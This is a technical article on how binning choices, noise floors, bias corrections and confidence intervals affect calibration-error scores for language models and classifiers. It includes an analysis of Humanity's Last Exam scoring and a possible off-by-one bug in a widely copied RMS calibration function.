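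On the standard scale, the three most common confidence values accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's answers, and each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. That group would contribute about 0.14 to the ECE if it had its own bin, and the model's average ECE was 0.15. For such a model, the other points in a reliability diagram have little effect on its ECE.

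Dai and Wang compared ten equal-width bins with ten equal-count bins for two of the models on MMLU. They repeated the comparison with a scale from 0 to 20.

| Model | Scale | ECE, equal-width | ECE, equal-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0 to 100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0 to 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

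On the 0-to-100 scale, switching between equal-width and equal-count bins changes the ECE by about a third, even though the answers and confidences are the same. GPT-5.2 is better calibrated than LLaMA-4-Maverick under either method, but someone who took GPT-5.2's equal-width ECE of 0.082 from one paper and LLaMA-4-Maverick's equal-count ECE of 0.078 from another would conclude the opposite.

ECE also depends on the number of bins. With 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, GPT-5.2's ECE on the 0-to-100 scale was 0.082, 0.095 and 0.102. The paper's text describes the change between 10 and 20 bins as up to about 13%, but 0.102 is 24% higher than 0.082.

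GPT-5.2 must have been underconfident at some confidence values and overconfident at others, because its ECE ranged from 0.051 to 0.102 depending on the bins. If it had been overconfident throughout, its ECE would have been the same in any set of bins. Each kind of error must have contributed at least half of the difference between the two ECE values, about 0.025. Some of these errors probably cancelled out in the wide equal-count bins at the low end of the scale.

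Dai and Wang recommend the 0-to-20 scale. With equal-width bins, it lowered the ECE by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and 0.033 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, but with equal-count bins it lowered the ECE by only 0.003 for both. That is no larger than an inconsistency in the paper, which lists GPT-5.2's equal-width ECE on the 0-to-20 scale as 0.054 in one table and 0.051 in another. The scales ranked in the same order with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, but the evidence that the shorter scale improves calibration depends heavily on using equal-width bins.

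Dai and Wang also measured, without using bins, how well confidence separates right from wrong answers relative to how well the model does the task itself. This is the better argument for the shorter scale. The ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 higher on the 0-to-20 scale for all six models and for a seventh, smaller one. For GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick, the improvement was the same size when the models' outputs were more random. The tests did not cover open-ended writing, and the direct comparison of binning methods covered only two models and one set of questions.

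### Whether rankings survive a change of bins

Many papers use calibration error only to pick the best model or method, so a shift in every score may not matter if the order stays the same. Nixon and colleagues tested whether the order does stay the same by ranking eight ways of correcting an image classifier's confidences, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins in turn. They measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was 0.59 for equal-count measures and 0.37 for equal-width ones, so the order could still change considerably with the number of bins, even for equal-count measures.

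In another experiment, however, they trained ten models on each of three image collections and compared how different calibration measures ranked the models. The rankings agreed more closely among equal-width measures than among equal-count measures on all three collections, with agreement of 0.58 against 0.51 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. So equal-count bins made rankings less sensitive to the number of bins, but not more consistent between measures in general.

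Later work is also mixed. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-count bins give a less biased estimate of the true calibration error, and it cites Kumar and colleagues' observation that such bins also rank correction methods more stably. *Understanding Model Calibration* cites 2020 work by Ashukha and colleagues, who found that ACE is sensitive to the choice of bins and ranks models inconsistently.

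Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty in two neural networks that detect an irregular heartbeat from a wrist sensor. Their test set had 15,377 recordings. On each network, the same methods ranked best and worst by ECE and by ACE. On the smaller network, only second and third place swapped. On the larger one, two methods that tied with an ECE of 0.055 had ACEs of 0.063 and 0.075. Bench and colleagues concluded that the choice of measure made no noteworthy difference to the ranking, which is fair for the best and worst methods but less so for methods with similar scores.

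*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins and 10 equal-count bins. In every case, the original confidences had the highest error and the same correction had the lowest. But the best correction beat its rival by 0.035 with ten equal-width bins and by 0.014 with ten equal-count bins.

Large differences in ECE are more likely to persist when the number of bins changes. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured the calibration of two language models in many languages and recomputed the ECE with 5 to 25 equal-width bins. Both models were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English at every number of bins. With ten or more bins, LLaMA-3's non-English ECE stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. A model that is overconfident at nearly every level of confidence would produce such a stable figure, because there is little underconfidence to offset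 the overconfidence within a bin.

Extreme bin counts can reverse a calibration ranking. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated versions of one image classifier trained on different subsets of the same training data. Whether the more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated depended on whether the calculation used 5 bins or 2,000. With 2,000 bins, the 10,000 test images average five per bin, and a model that spreads its confidences over many bins accumulates chance error in all of them. A model that gives nearly every image the same confidence has only a few well-filled bins, so it looks better calibrated even though its confidence is less informative.

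## Why a perfectly calibrated model still scores above zero

On the invented data, no model, however well calibrated, could score exactly zero with the five bins. Bin A has only five answers, so its accuracy cannot be 0.10 and its gap would be at least 0.10. The other bins usually miss the diagonal by chance too. The ECE and the RMS calibration error ignore the direction of each gap, so the gaps add up instead of cancelling.

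The noise floor is the score a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to get from chance alone. An RMS calibration error of 0.051 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the floor is 0.005 or 0.05.

### The size of the floor

If a model is perfectly calibrated, a bin's expected squared gap is the square of its standard error, $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$, where $p_k$ is the bin's confidence. The squared RMS error weights each bin by its share of the answers, $n_k/n$, so chance adds

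$$\frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k} = \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n}$$

per bin. The bin's own count cancels. A bin with five answers has a much noisier gap than a bin with 800, but it also has a much smaller weight, and the two effects offset each other exactly. What matters is only how close the bin's confidence is to 0.5.

| Bin | Answers | $p_k(1-p_k)$ | Expected from chance (squared) | Observed (squared) |
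|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.090 | 0.000090 | 0.000450 |
| B | 10 | 0.210 | 0.000210 | 0.000400 |
| C | 25 | 0.250 | 0.000250 | 0.000250 |
| D | 160 | 0.192 | 0.000192 | 0.000256 |
| E | 800 | 0.038 | 0.000038 | 0.001280 |
| Sum | 1,000 | | 0.000781 | 0.002636 |

Chance alone would give a calibrated model an RMS error of roughly 0.028, the square root of the average squared score, 0.000781. The average RMS score is slightly lower, about 0.026. If the bins counted equally, the first figure would rise to 0.100.

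Weighting therefore cuts the floor by almost three quarters, but the sparse bins A, B and C, which hold 4% of the answers, still contribute 70% of the squared floor. They also contribute 42% of the observed squared score, and bin C's contribution to that score is exactly the amount expected by chance.

A perfectly calibrated model would also have an expected ECE above zero, about 0.013 here, compared with the observed 0.044. The sparse bins A, B and C matter less for the ECE, contributing only 30% of that 0.013. A bin's expected absolute gap shrinks only with the square root of its count, while its weight grows in proportion to its count, so larger bins contribute more noise than smaller ones.

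### How the floor grows with the number of bins

Since each occupied bin adds its own $p_k(1-p_k)/n$, more bins mean a higher floor. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* works out an exact case, a calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $K$ equal-width bins, its expected squared score is

$$\frac{K}{6n}\left(1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right).$$

The 1/6 is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the whole range, and the term in brackets is the chance that a given bin receives any answers at all. The roots of these values are:

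| Bins | 200 answers | 1,000 answers | 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 0.112 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.058 |

With 15 bins and 200 answers, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured calibration error of about 11 percentage points. Using four times as many answers halves this error, and using four times as many bins doubles it, as long as no bins are left empty.

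Kängsepp and colleagues prove that calculating the ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test answers, with one adjustable height per bin, and then measuring how far the curve lies from the diagonal. Any fitted curve follows some of the noise in its data, so this one departs from the diagonal even when the model is perfectly calibrated. A curve with more adjustable heights follows more of the noise.

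### Binning also hides error

With unlimited data the noise floor vanishes and an opposite error remains. Let $g(p)$ be the difference between a model's true accuracy at confidence $p$ and $p$ itself. With unlimited answers, a bin's calibration gap is the average of $g(p)$ over the answers in the bin. The average of the squares exceeds the square of that average by the variance of $g$ within the bin, so

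$$\text{binned error}^2 = \text{true error}^2 - \text{average variance of } g \text{ within bins}.$$

For a fixed set of bins, the binned value can be lower than the true one but never higher, because opposite errors inside a bin cancel. The same holds for the ECE.

The binned error can miss nearly all of the true error. For any set of bins and any model with a continuous range of confidences, Kumar and colleagues construct a population of cases for which the binned error is 0 and the true RMS error is at least 0.49. For example, in a bin around 0.5, the model could always be right at half of the exact confidence values and always wrong at the other half.

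No formula can reliably estimate calibration error from a sample without an assumption, usually that true accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Suppose all of a model's confidences lie close to 0.5 and no two are equal. If every answer has an even chance of being right, the squared calibration error is practically 0. If instead half of the exact confidence values are always right and the other half always wrong, it is 0.25. A sample in which no confidence repeats looks the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* states a general version of this limit, which does not shrink as the sample grows. Percentages that a language model writes as whole numbers largely avoid this problem, since there are at most 101 of them and they repeat.

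Kumar and colleagues also looked for the understatement in practice. They used VGG16, an image classifier that was right on 64.3% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 20,000 images to correct its confidences with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, another 5,000 to set the boundaries of equal-count bins, and 25,000 to measure the remaining error. With the usual 15 bins, the error was about 0.02. It rose with more bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. They found a similar rise on CIFAR-10 and concluded that recalibrated models were less calibrated than earlier papers had reported.

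Some of that rise could be chance, because using more bins also raises the noise floor. With 25,000 images, though, chance alone would raise a score from 0.02 to 0.04 only with well over 100 bins, even if every confidence were 0.5, where noise is greatest.

Both errors affect an ECE measured on real data. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, call them the binning bias and the statistical bias. They show that the measured ECE is on average at least as large as the binned error that unlimited data would give, and that this binned error is at most the true error. The measured ECE can therefore be above or below the true error, and its value alone doesn't show which.

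### Subtracting the expected noise

Of the two errors, the noise is easier to remove. Kumar and colleagues adopted an estimator that meteorologists had proposed in 2012, which subtracts a correction from each squared gap:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left[g_k^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_k(1-\text{acc}_k)}{n_k-1}\right].$$

If the bin's true accuracy is $a_k$, the observed squared gap is on average too large by $a_k(1-a_k)/n_k$, the variance of the observed accuracy. We don't know $a_k$, but the observed $\text{acc}_k(1-\text{acc}_k)$ averages $a_k(1-a_k)$ times $(n_k-1)/n_k$, so dividing it by $n_k-1$ gives the right correction on average.

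| Bin | Squared gap | Correction | Difference | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0900 | 0.0600 | 0.0300 | 0.000150 |
| B | 0.0400 | 0.0278 | 0.0122 | 0.000122 |
| C | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0000 | 0.000000 |
| D | 0.0016 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 | 0.000045 |
| E | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.001206 |
| Sum | | | | 0.001523 |

The RMS calibration error falls from 0.051 to 0.039. Bin E's share of the squared total rises from 49% to 79%, while the combined share of bins A, B and C falls from 42% to 18%. These shares fit the evidence better, because bin E is the only bin whose gap is not plausibly due to chance.

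Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction also reduces the number of answers needed. To estimate the squared error to within half its value, the uncorrected formula needs a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the corrected one needs a number proportional to the square root of the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore takes about 100 times as many answers without the correction and about ten times as many with it. In their test on CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones to the error measured on all 7,000 evaluation images, especially with small samples or many bins.

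The correction divides by zero when a bin holds a single answer. The corrected total can also be negative, and often is for a perfectly calibrated model, because its average there is zero. People usually report a negative total as zero. The correction is exact only for squared gaps. Kumar and colleagues suggest an approximate correction for the ECE but give no guarantee for it.

Subtracting noise also doesn't undo cancellation. With one group per stated confidence instead of five bins, the same correction lowers the invented model's RMS error from 0.059 to 0.045, which is still above 0.039.

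Researchers need a similar correction when they estimate a language model's accuracy on each question from repeated answers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the squared difference between a confidence and the share of $k$ answers that were right, then subtracts the same expression with $k$ in place of the number of answers in the bin. That correction is the same for every method of producing confidences, so it never changes how the methods rank, but the correction to a binned score depends on how each model's answers fall into bins and can change which model looks better calibrated.

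### Simulations with a known answer

The true calibration error is unknown for real data, so it is hard to tell how wrong an estimate is. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, by Roelofs and colleagues at Google Research, avoids this problem by simulating data for which the true error is known. The researchers took the outputs of ten image classifiers, built from four network designs and three image collections, and fitted a smooth distribution of confidences and a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence to each. They calculated the true RMS error from those two curves. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the same curves, computed the usual estimates on each, and compared the average estimate with the true error.

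The standard estimate, with 15 equal-width bins, was biased, most of all for perfectly calibrated models. With 5,000 answers, the bias was still up to 2 percentage points. The formula above gives 2.2 percentage points for that case if confidences are spread evenly. With 200 answers, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

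Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins had a smaller bias than equal-width bins on all three image collections, which they attribute to the crowding of confidences near 1. As the test set grows, a few answers begin to land in the lower equal-width bins, too few to estimate each bin's accuracy well. The advantage of equal-count bins was smaller on ImageNet, where the confidences were less crowded.

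A low-confidence bin adds its full $p_k(1-p_k)/n$ to the noise floor as soon as it holds one answer, whereas equal-count binning pools the few low-confidence answers into one or two bins. On the invented data, the floor is 0.033 for ten equal-width bins and, if the software breaks ties at random, 0.026 for ten equal-count bins.

Bias also affected the choice of correction method. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used different estimates to choose the best of three methods. The standard estimate led to the same choice as their best reconstruction of the truth for three classifiers, and their own estimate did so for seven.

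### Choosing the number of bins

Their own estimate uses the sweep rule from the previous section, which increases the number of equal-count bins until accuracy dips from one bin to the next. A sensibly trained model's true accuracy should not fall as its confidence rises, so they take a dip as noise and a sign that the bins have become too small.

In the simulations, the sweep rule did best for miscalibrated models, particularly with small test sets. For perfectly calibrated models, the best number of bins was four or fewer, but the rule chose too many, and the corrected estimator with equal-count bins was less biased. A researcher might therefore prefer the corrected estimator for a model that has just been recalibrated and the sweep rule for one that has not.

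*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its language-model measurements. The sweep suits scores with many decimals better than stated percentages. In the invented data, accuracy rises at each of the eight stated values, so if tied answers are split proportionally, the sweep finds no dip in accuracy, continues to one answer per bin and returns 0.059. If the software shuffles ties instead, neighbouring bins within a large tied group have equal expected accuracy, and the sweep stops wherever the shuffle happens to produce a dip.

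Theory gives a rule that needs only the number of answers. Futami and Fujisawa bound the combined bias of the ECE with $B$ equal-width bins by

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}},$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the true accuracy curve. Fewer bins enlarge the first term and more bins enlarge the second. The best compromise is the cube-root rule mentioned earlier, and halving the bound takes eight times as many answers. With 1,000 answers and a slope of 1, the bound is smallest at 23 bins, where it equals 0.27. A guarantee that the ECE is within 0.27 of the truth is useless for a model whose ECE is 0.044, so the result says more about how bin counts should grow than about which one to pick.

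On simulated data, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* compared four ways to set the number of bins: ten, $n^{1/3}$, $\sqrt{n}$ and $n/20$, which give 10, 10, 32 and 50 bins for 1,000 answers. The $n/20$ rule persistently overestimated the error, because the floor is proportional to the number of bins per answer, which that rule holds constant. Ten bins missed most of the error when the true accuracy curve had many wiggles. The $n^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt{n}$ rules eventually came close, but needed larger samples the more the curve wiggled. On product reviews, ten bins worked well for two of four sentiment classifiers but not the other two. That comparison is less decisive than the simulated one because its reference value was a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

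Computing the ECE amounts to fitting a curve, so Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation. They fit the curve on part of the test set with various numbers of bins and keep the number whose curve best predicts the remaining answers.

Practice has changed less than theory. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests the confidence of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, uses ten equal-width bins for its ECE and notes that its results are sensitive to that choice.

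### Testing a score against chance

The simulation behind consistency bars can also test an overall calibration score. The evaluator keeps the model's confidences fixed and computes the RMS calibration error of each simulated set of answers. These errors form a null distribution, which shows the scores a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) points out that this works with any calibration estimator, because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

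For the invented data, about 5% of calibrated models would score above 0.043 and about 1% would reach the observed 0.051. The result is significant at the usual 5% level, though far less so than bin E's gap on its own. The RMS error combines bin E's strong evidence with noise from bins A, B and C, so it is not very sensitive to a small error in a full bin.

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which medical statisticians devised for risk models, weights the bins differently. It measures each gap in standard errors, squares it and adds up the results:

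$$\sum_k \frac{n_k\, g_k^2}{\text{conf}_k(1-\text{conf}_k)}.$$

The five bins contribute 5.0, 1.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 33.3, which makes 42.6. For a model fitted on other data, the textbook comparison is a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which gives a calibrated model about a 1 in 20 million chance of scoring at least this high. But a calibrated model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five answers in bin A right, and that bin alone would then contribute 45. The textbook figure is far too small because the approximation fails in tiny bins. Simulating the statistic's null distribution avoids the problem, and so does merging the small bins before looking at the results.

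A test only checks whether chance could explain the score. Lane notes that with a large enough sample, a test will always reject perfect calibration, since no real model is perfectly calibrated, so a tiny p-value from a million answers may reflect a harmless error. With a small sample, a test can miss a large error. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, with evenly spread confidences and a 5% false alarm rate, it took more than 10,000 answers to reliably detect a true error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 answers, the error had to exceed 10 points to be detected reliably.

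### Intervals for the error

An interval also shows how large the error might be. The common method is the bootstrap, but it inflates calibration error by adding noise twice. The observed accuracies already scatter around the true ones, and the resampled accuracies scatter around the observed ones. On the invented data, bootstrap scores would centre on about 0.060, compared with the observed score of 0.051 and the corrected score of 0.039.

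Correcting each resampled score does not fully solve the problem. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, simulated 1,000 test sets of 100 answers and checked how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true calibration error. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often than that for models with small errors, the ones people most want to certify as calibrated.

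A confidence interval is difficult to construct because the estimate's spread shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a miscalibrated model but faster for a calibrated one, by an amount that depends on the bins. Sun and colleagues therefore start from a corrected estimate similar to the one above, build an interval that cannot extend below zero, and include zero only if the estimate is small enough for a calibrated model to have produced it. Their intervals reached the nominal coverage in most of their simulations and were shorter than those from the other valid methods they tried.

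The choice of interval method can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data, the corrected RMS calibration error was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval of 2.97% to 11.30% suggests miscalibration, but the new interval of 0 to 8.27% does not rule out perfect calibration.

Intervals also help to compare models, since Lane says formal tests for this are rare. Sun and colleagues measured two corrections of the same image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. One left an error of 5.20% (90% interval 4.26% to 5.99%) and the other 7.66% (6.80% to 8.43%), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. On a second classifier, the same corrections left errors of 5.84% and 6.18% with largely overlapping intervals, so their ranking is less certain, which the scores alone would not show.

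They also tested four small language models on 100 business-ethics questions from MMLU, asking each to state its confidence. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECEs were 37.26%, 13.92%, 9.02% and 7.20%. Only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. Each bin held an average of only five answers, so chance can account for a good deal of a score as high as the second model's 13.92%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a developer whose interval touches zero can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the given data. This argument is easier to make with a small test set, because fewer questions give a wider interval. The upper end of the interval is more informative, but it depends on assumptions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, cite proofs that nobody can construct a reliable upper limit for the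 ECE in general, because errors may alternate too finely for any sample to reveal them. Sun and colleagues assume that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence and that confidences cover the whole possible range, with every bin filling up as the data grow. Language models that state 95% or 100% most of the time do not meet the second condition, so the interval's nominal 90% coverage is only approximate for them.

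## The RMS error in practice: Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. Each model must state a confidence with every answer, and the leaderboard lists each model's RMS calibration error next to its accuracy. In December 2026 those errors ranged from 20% to 89%, compared with about 5% for the invented model.

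### Collecting a confidence for every answer

Nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. The model is instructed to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then copies out the confidence score and judges whether the answer matches the answer key. If the response gives no score, o3-mini has to record 100.

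This rule can greatly increase a model's calibration error. A response that breaks off before the answer counts as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. Suppose a model gets 20% of the questions right and states a confidence of 20% each time, except in one response in ten, where it states none. Its stated confidences are perfectly calibrated, yet its RMS calibration error would be 24%. The same instruction to the judge also appears on the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made evaluations.

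The way the questions were chosen also raises the errors. Before human review, the organisers tried each candidate question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen this way. If it gives 1,000 candidate questions a confidence of 80% and gets 800 right, the filter discards those 800 and keeps the 200 it got wrong. The model would still get a few of these right on a second try, because its answers vary.

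The filter can't fully explain these errors, though. The original results include four of the models used for the filtering (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), and their errors were between 83% and 89%. Four models that weren't used for the filtering had errors between 73% and 87%.

### Runs of 100 answers

Phan and colleagues credit their code for the RMS calibration error to *PixMix* (2021), a paper by Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues about training image classifiers on pictures mixed with fractals and other images. *PixMix* used the error as one of several safety measures, and its training method halved the error on corrupted photographs. The code uses the equal-count bins of Nguyen and O'Connor, which Hendrycks had already applied in 2018, as Nixon and colleagues note.

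Phan and colleagues don't give the bin size. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard page, the calculation uses the code's default settings, and a published copy of related code defaults to 100 answers per bin. With that size, the code sorts the answers by confidence, splits them into bins of 100 (adding any left over to the last bin), and takes the square root of the weighted sum of the bins' squared calibration gaps.

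The 2,500 questions form 25 runs. Each run adds $p(1-p)/2500$ to the squared noise floor, so the floor is at most 5 percentage points. Chance therefore adds less than one point to an error of 20% and even less to one of 80%.

The table shows the calculation for the invented data set, with tied answers split proportionally.

| Run | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Share × squared gap |
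|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.637 | +0.043 | 0.00018 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.703 | −0.047 | 0.00022 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.913 | +0.013 | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 0.920 | 0.915 | −0.005 | 0.00000 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.950 | 0.919 | −0.031 | 0.00010 each |
| 7 | 0.960 | 0.920 | −0.040 | 0.00016 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 1.000 | 0.925 | −0.075 | 0.00056 each |
| Sum | | | | 0.00246 |

The RMS calibration error is the square root of 0.00246, or 0.050. More than two thirds of the sum comes from the last three runs.

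The real code doesn't split ties proportionally, and its sorting function doesn't guarantee the order of equal values. If the sort put all 24 wrong answers with confidence 1.00 into run 9, the error would be 0.080 instead of 0.050.

### A copy of the code that skips the last run

The copy with the default of 100 is in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, part of pytorch-ood, a Python library for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. The library's documentation credits the function to another of Hendrycks's code repositories. The function builds the runs as described above, then loops over `range(len(bins) - 1)`. Python counts from zero, so `range(len(bins))` would cover every run. Subtracting 1 skips the last run, which contains the most confident answers.

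Those answers still count in the total used to calculate the shares, so the effect is the same as giving the last run a gap of zero. On the invented data, the RMS calibration error falls from 0.050 to 0.044. Removing the last 100 answers from the total as well would give 0.046.

The skipped run is where an overconfident model tends to have its largest gap, and it holds the answers users are most likely to trust. Skipping it also makes the order of tied answers matter more. If the sort put all 24 wrong answers with confidence 1.00 into the last run, the calculation would leave them out and the error would be 0.026.

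The slip matters more on smaller tests. ImageNet classifiers are usually tested on 50,000 images, so the last run holds 0.2% of them, which may be why nobody noticed. In a test of 1,000 questions, the last run holds 10%. With 100 to 199 answers, there is only one run, and the function returns an error of exactly 0 for any model.

The scoring code for Humanity's Last Exam may not have the same slip, because different versions of this function are in circulation. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) includes a function with much the same structure and some identical lines, but its loop covers every run, and it drops answers without a confidence instead of setting them to 100. The exam's scoring code is public, so anyone who relies on the exam's figures can check the loop.

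Lee and Chowdhary used runs of 50. They showed seven models 2,000 true statements, and in each prompt the user claimed to know that the statement was correct, to know that it was incorrect, or not to know. Every model's calibration error was lowest when the user was right and highest when the user was wrong, with a difference of about 68 percentage points for o3-mini and 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lee and Chowdhary conclude that disagreement from users destabilises a model's judgement of its own confidence. But o3-mini's accuracy also rose by over 35% when the user was right and fell by nearly 30% when the user was wrong, so its calibration error would have changed a lot even if its confidence had stayed the same.

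Skipping a run matters more on a small test. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent computer science papers and to state a confidence in each proof. It followed Humanity's Last Exam and used "the released implementation" with runs of 40, which makes eight runs of 40 and a last run of 78. If the code skips the last run, it ignores 20% of the answers. Including that run would then raise the reported error for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort from 19.1% to about 21% if the run's gap were typical, and further if its gap were larger than the rest.

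### Reported errors below the minimum

The published results allow an indirect test, because the RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers, however they are binned. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, an April 2025 Scale AI blog post by Han, Lee and colleagues, lists all three figures as percentages for four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam.

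| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference | Reported RMS error | Difference, last run skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85.0 | 83 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 82.6 | 80 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 58.9 | 57 | 57.7 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34.7 | 34 | 34.0 |

The reported errors for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini are below the minimum by more than rounding can explain. For o3, rounding might be enough.

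The last column shows what the minimum would become if the code skipped the last run and every run had the same gap. With 2,500 questions, the code would count 96% of the answers, so the minimum would be multiplied by $\sqrt{0.96}$. The version of o3-mini in the comparison answered only the roughly 2,150 questions without images, so its last run would hold about 150 answers, or 7%. The adjusted figures are all within one point of the reported errors.

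This is good evidence for a skipped run but not proof, because the average confidence and the RMS error might come from different sets of answers. For example, only one of the calculations might have included the missing confidences recorded as 100. The two figures might also come from separate runs of the test.

Skipping a run lowers an error of 85% by only about two points, so it would not change the overall picture on Humanity's Last Exam. The skipped run matters more to someone who copies the function for a smaller test.

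### Comparing o3 with random numbers

Han and colleagues tested whether o3 and o4-mini were really better calibrated than the earlier models, as their lower errors suggested. They kept each model's answers but replaced every confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. For o3, the random confidences gave an error of 36%, close to the 34% from its own confidences. The other three models had much higher errors with their own confidences than with random ones: 57% against 39% for o4-mini, 80% against 42% for o3-mini and 83% against 45% for o1. Han and colleagues concluded that o3 was not significantly better than the random baseline.

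The baseline has a simple formula. If the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and say nothing about which answers are right, a model with accuracy $a$ has a squared error of

$$\int_0^1 (x-a)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{12} + \left(\frac{1}{2}-a\right)^2.$$

For the four models, in the same order as above, this gives errors of 41%, 43%, 47% and 51%. These are four to six points higher than the reported baselines, although a single random draw should vary by only about half a point. Skipping the most confident run would lower the errors to 38%, 40%, 41% and 48%, which removes at least half of each difference. The baselines are therefore also evidence of a skipped run, but something else must be lowering them too for o3 and o1.

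o3's own error is harder to explain. Han and colleagues describe its confidences as nearly uniform. They also plotted its accuracy in ten equal-width bins and saw no strong relation between accuracy and confidence. If o3's accuracy had been 20% at every level of confidence, then evenly spread confidences averaging 55% would give an error of about 45%, or 42% with the last run skipped. The reported error is 34%. Either o3's accuracy rose with its confidence more than the description suggests, or the calculation differs in some other way.

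Readers can't settle this from the plotted points, because the plot uses equal-width bins and the score uses equal-count ones. Han and colleagues warn that because most models get low scores on this test, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence on average.

### The same models on easy questions

To check whether o3 was just less confident about everything, Han and colleagues gave the four models the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. All four got between 96% and 97% right. The average confidence was 100% for o1 and o3-mini and 99% for o4-mini, and their calibration errors were 3% or 4%. The low confidence that had helped o3's calibration on Humanity's Last Exam made it underconfident on GSM8K, where its average confidence was 84% and its calibration error was 24%.

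Some of o3's low confidence depended on the wording of the prompt. Han and colleagues added a request to explain the confidence score, and o3 stopped giving scores between 0 and 50. Its average confidence rose to 90% and its error fell to 9%. Yet o3 never wrote the explanation that the prompt asked for, so its reasons for the low scores remained unknown. The prompt made little difference to the other models. (The results with this prompt list o1 with an accuracy of 93.3%, an average confidence of 100% and an error of 4%. That is also below the minimum, and by more than a skipped run would normally explain with about 7,500 questions. Since Han and colleagues report that accuracy did not change, the 93.3 is probably a misprint.)

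From GSM8K to the harder Humanity's Last Exam, o1's accuracy fell by 88 percentage points and its confidence by 7, while o3's accuracy fell by 76 points and its confidence by 29. Han and colleagues conclude that the models are "not completely uncalibrated", which is fair, but even o3's confidence fell by well under half as much as its accuracy.

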